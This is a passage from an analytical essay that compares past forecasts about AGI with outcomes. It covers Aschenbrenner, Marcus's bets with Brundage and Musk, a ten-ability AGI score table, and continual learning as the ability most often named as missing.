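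He expected the economic value of models to grow tenfold every year or two. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue grew about 14-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, which fits the slower end of that range.

He was less accurate about where the progress would come from. He expected better base models to provide a large share of it, though he warned that developers might run out of internet text. OpenAI's base models barely improved between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, and most of the progress in that period came from unhobbling. His main forecast, that AI could do the job of an AI researcher by 2027, is still open.

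An August 2024 article on Lawfare objected to Aschenbrenner's comparison of GPT-4 with a smart high-school student. It argued that few high-school students can write a grocery list in iambic pentameter, but almost all of them can be trusted not to invent court cases or recommend glue to thicken pizza sauce. This objection repeats Marcus's ninth limit, and it has held up better than most objections to Aschenbrenner.

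### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a numerical score for AGI, with up to ten points for each of ten abilities. It defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of statistics on which human test scores rise and fall together. Marcus and Bengio are among the coauthors.

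The definition names abilities but no method for supplying them, so there is no route to check.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Supplied |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | Supplied |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | Supplied |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 | Supplied |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Partly supplied: strong on text, weak on pictures and sound |
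| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | Still lacking, unless notes count |
| Retrieving memories | 4 | 4 | Partly supplied: fluent, but still invents facts |
| Vision | 0 | 4 | Partly supplied |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 | Partly supplied |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Partly supplied |
| Total | 27 | 57 | – |

GPT-5 lost one of its points for reasoning on a test that requires inferring an unstated sorting rule from feedback of "right" or "wrong". GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that this gap has closed.

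The total rose 30 points in about two and a half years, while the score for storing memories stayed at zero. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system that can't retain anything new from one session to the next should be called generally intelligent, however high its other scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an alternative to the simple average.

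The missing-piece forecast depends heavily on how the scores are averaged. With an equally weighted arithmetic mean, perfect long-term memory would raise GPT-5's score from 57 to 67, and no single ability could add more than ten points. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten percentage scores and takes the tenth root, gives GPT-5 a zero because one of its scores is zero. Perfect memory would raise that to 61. The two sides disagree about whether abilities simply add up, as the first calculation assumes, or each one is indispensable, as the second assumes.

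Todd adds in *Do we already have AGI?* that models were still weaker than human experts at some especially important skills, such as novel research and leading a company. The claim about novel research already looks dated for mathematics.

### Bets and dated forecasts

LeCun made one of the clearest predictions in a January 2022 interview with Lex Fridman. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves with it. LeCun believed that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. By March 2023, GPT-4 was answering such questions correctly. Writers may seldom state the rule, but they often describe people carrying trays and bumping into tables. His broader complaint, that machines are bad at handling objects, has proved much more accurate.

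The 2021 paper that introduced MATH, a set of contest problems, said that making models larger was not a practical way to achieve strong mathematical reasoning on its own, and that researchers would probably need new algorithms. The best score at the time was about 5%. According to *Situational Awareness*, it was 50% a year later, far above what professional forecasters had expected. The paper's forecast was only partly wrong, because the Google model that reached 50% relied on writing out its steps and taking majority votes among its answers, as well as on its size.

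Marcus wrote in 2018 that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall", and worried that disappointment could cause a sharp fall in funding. Neither happened. He has done much better when disputing optimistic forecasts. In 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus publicly offered to bet against this, and he reports in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* that an investor offered to raise the stake to $10 million. The deadline passed without such an AI.

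He also predicted that no single system would solve more than four of ten specified tasks by the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* marks this correct, with the estimate that AI could perhaps do one of them. It marks as false the March 2025 forecast by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Anthropic reported that share for its own code in September 2026, a year after the forecast's deadline.

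The ten tasks come from a bet that Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, announced on December 30, 2024. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027:

- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes
- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text
- write obituaries as good as those in the *New York Times*, with nothing invented
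- master the basics of almost any new video game within hours
- write persuasive legal briefs that cite no imaginary cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert
- write a Pulitzer-caliber book
- write an Oscar-caliber screenplay
- make a Nobel-caliber scientific discovery
- translate proofs from mathematics papers into a form a computer can check

Marcus pays $2,000 to charity if he loses the bet, and Brundage pays $20,000 if he loses, so the terms favor Brundage only if his chance of winning is above 91%. On the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 early forecasters put Brundage's chance at 17%.

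That now looks too low. Models have learned unfamiliar games in minutes, they write many computer-checked proofs, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis at least resembles a Nobel-caliber discovery, though the judges might object that a mathematician was involved. But Brundage loses if AI fails more than two of the tasks. If it can't write the book or the screenplay, he needs all eight of the others. Three of those (the obituaries, the briefs and the code) require work with no invented facts or hidden errors, so Marcus could still win solely because AI is unreliable.

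Wadhwa and Marcus might have lost an older bet, which Musk didn't accept. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) challenged his expectation of AGI by 2029. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that AI would manage more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements before 2030, which would have been enough for Musk to win.

Little evidence so far supports forecasts that one ability would bring an abrupt gain. The designers of the Winograd test expected its solution to open the way to much more capable agents, but it didn't. Marcus wrote in 2018 that if systems could set their own goals and solve problems as abstractly as a child does, "major progress might quickly follow", but he didn't say how much or how quickly. Aschenbrenner expects a "somewhat discontinuous" rise in economic value, but not until 2027. The one great jump in public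 use so far came with ChatGPT, which could follow instructions, an ability that neither Lake and colleagues nor Marcus had listed as missing.

### Why people can disagree about the results

Nine of Marcus's ten headings contain the words "thus far", so they describe the networks of 2018 and later progress can't prove them wrong. His forecast is that deep learning needed other techniques alongside it, but he can count almost any addition, such as a Python interpreter, as one of them.

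Standards also change after a success. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, Marcus replied that Huang had given no evidence and no definition. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts by helping to write a definition of AGI and then shifting the debate to the tasks in his bet, several of which would be better tests of superintelligence. The accusation is only partly fair. The tasks are too hard for most adults, but Marcus published them ten months before the definition and almost two years before the model Huang was praising.

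Optimists do the same thing in the other direction. Aschenbrenner complained in 2024 that people were starting to define AGI down to "just as really good chatbot". A fixed list of abilities helps with this. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* says Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities are hard to narrow quietly once results are in, but that the definition doesn't specify whether prompted performance is enough. This makes the verdict on memory awkward, because chatbots can save notes about a user and read them back later, but Reynolds calls such methods a way to "fake persistence".

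Some tests require less than their designers intended. Marcus proposed four challenges in 2018. One was an eighth-grade science exam, which he chose because some of its questions required inference and general knowledge. In September 2019 a system from the Allen Institute for AI got more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions right, but hardly anything changed as a result. Another challenge was a robot that could assemble IKEA shelves from the instructions, and robots that assemble furniture are still in the laboratory. Whether Marcus looks badly wrong or right therefore depends on which of these two challenges is used to judge him.

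Aschenbrenner's rule that you should never bet against deep learning rests on a biased sample. He based it on how often skeptics had said deep learning couldn't do something and were quickly proved wrong, but those failures make better stories than correct predictions, such as that robots would stay clumsy for another year. Across the four lists, developers have fully supplied about a third of the 31 items and partly supplied more than half. The lists overlap, so these aren't 31 independent forecasts.

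### What people say is missing now

The missing ingredient named most often in 2026 is the ability to learn continuously from experience. Richard Sutton has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to work on it. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says that all natural learning is continual and that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. The usual obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on something new damages what it learned before. Sutton calls this "totally curable". He and Javed are aiming for a trillion-parameter mind that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

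Byrnes names nearly the same gap but expects far more from closing it. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, he said that a language model might well invent a new mathematical concept but couldn't spend months building further concepts on top of it, because the knowledge would be in its notes instead of its weights. He doubts that millions of language models sealed in a box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore, would develop science and technology from nothing, as people did. He thinks the next kind of AI could do every human job, and expects it to bring catastrophe or utopia before mass unemployment.

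Byrnes used to say that language models would plateau, but because they keep improving, he now says that they will never match the brain on some dimensions. That is more accurate but harder to test. Shapira suggested that developers might get around the problem by having a program take notes on the model's work and retrain it every few days. Byrnes didn't answer directly, but said that AI companies had put enormous effort into coding, so people shouldn't assume that models will do as well elsewhere. Later in the interview he said that if anyone did get language models to learn in an open-ended way, the models would become less friendly and more ruthless. He also made a claim that could be tested. He guesses that if he spent a year inventing a strange programming language and kept it off the internet, he would still use it better than Claude Code could.

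LeCun and Chollet emphasize learning from few examples. LeCun gives the example of a teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours, and Chollet and his colleagues link sufficiently efficient adaptation to paradigm-shifting invention. Models can already learn from few examples within a prompt. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro used a dictionary and a grammar book to learn to translate a language that was hardly on the internet. But models cannot acquire lasting skills as efficiently.

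Marcus and the Google paper *Humanity's First Exam* both stress consistency, but people who call it a missing ingredient rarely forecast that it will bring a leap. It can improve gradually, and it would mainly save people from checking answers. For the consultant who saves 12% of the working year by delegating self-contained tasks, perfectly reliable answers would raise the saving to only about 20%.
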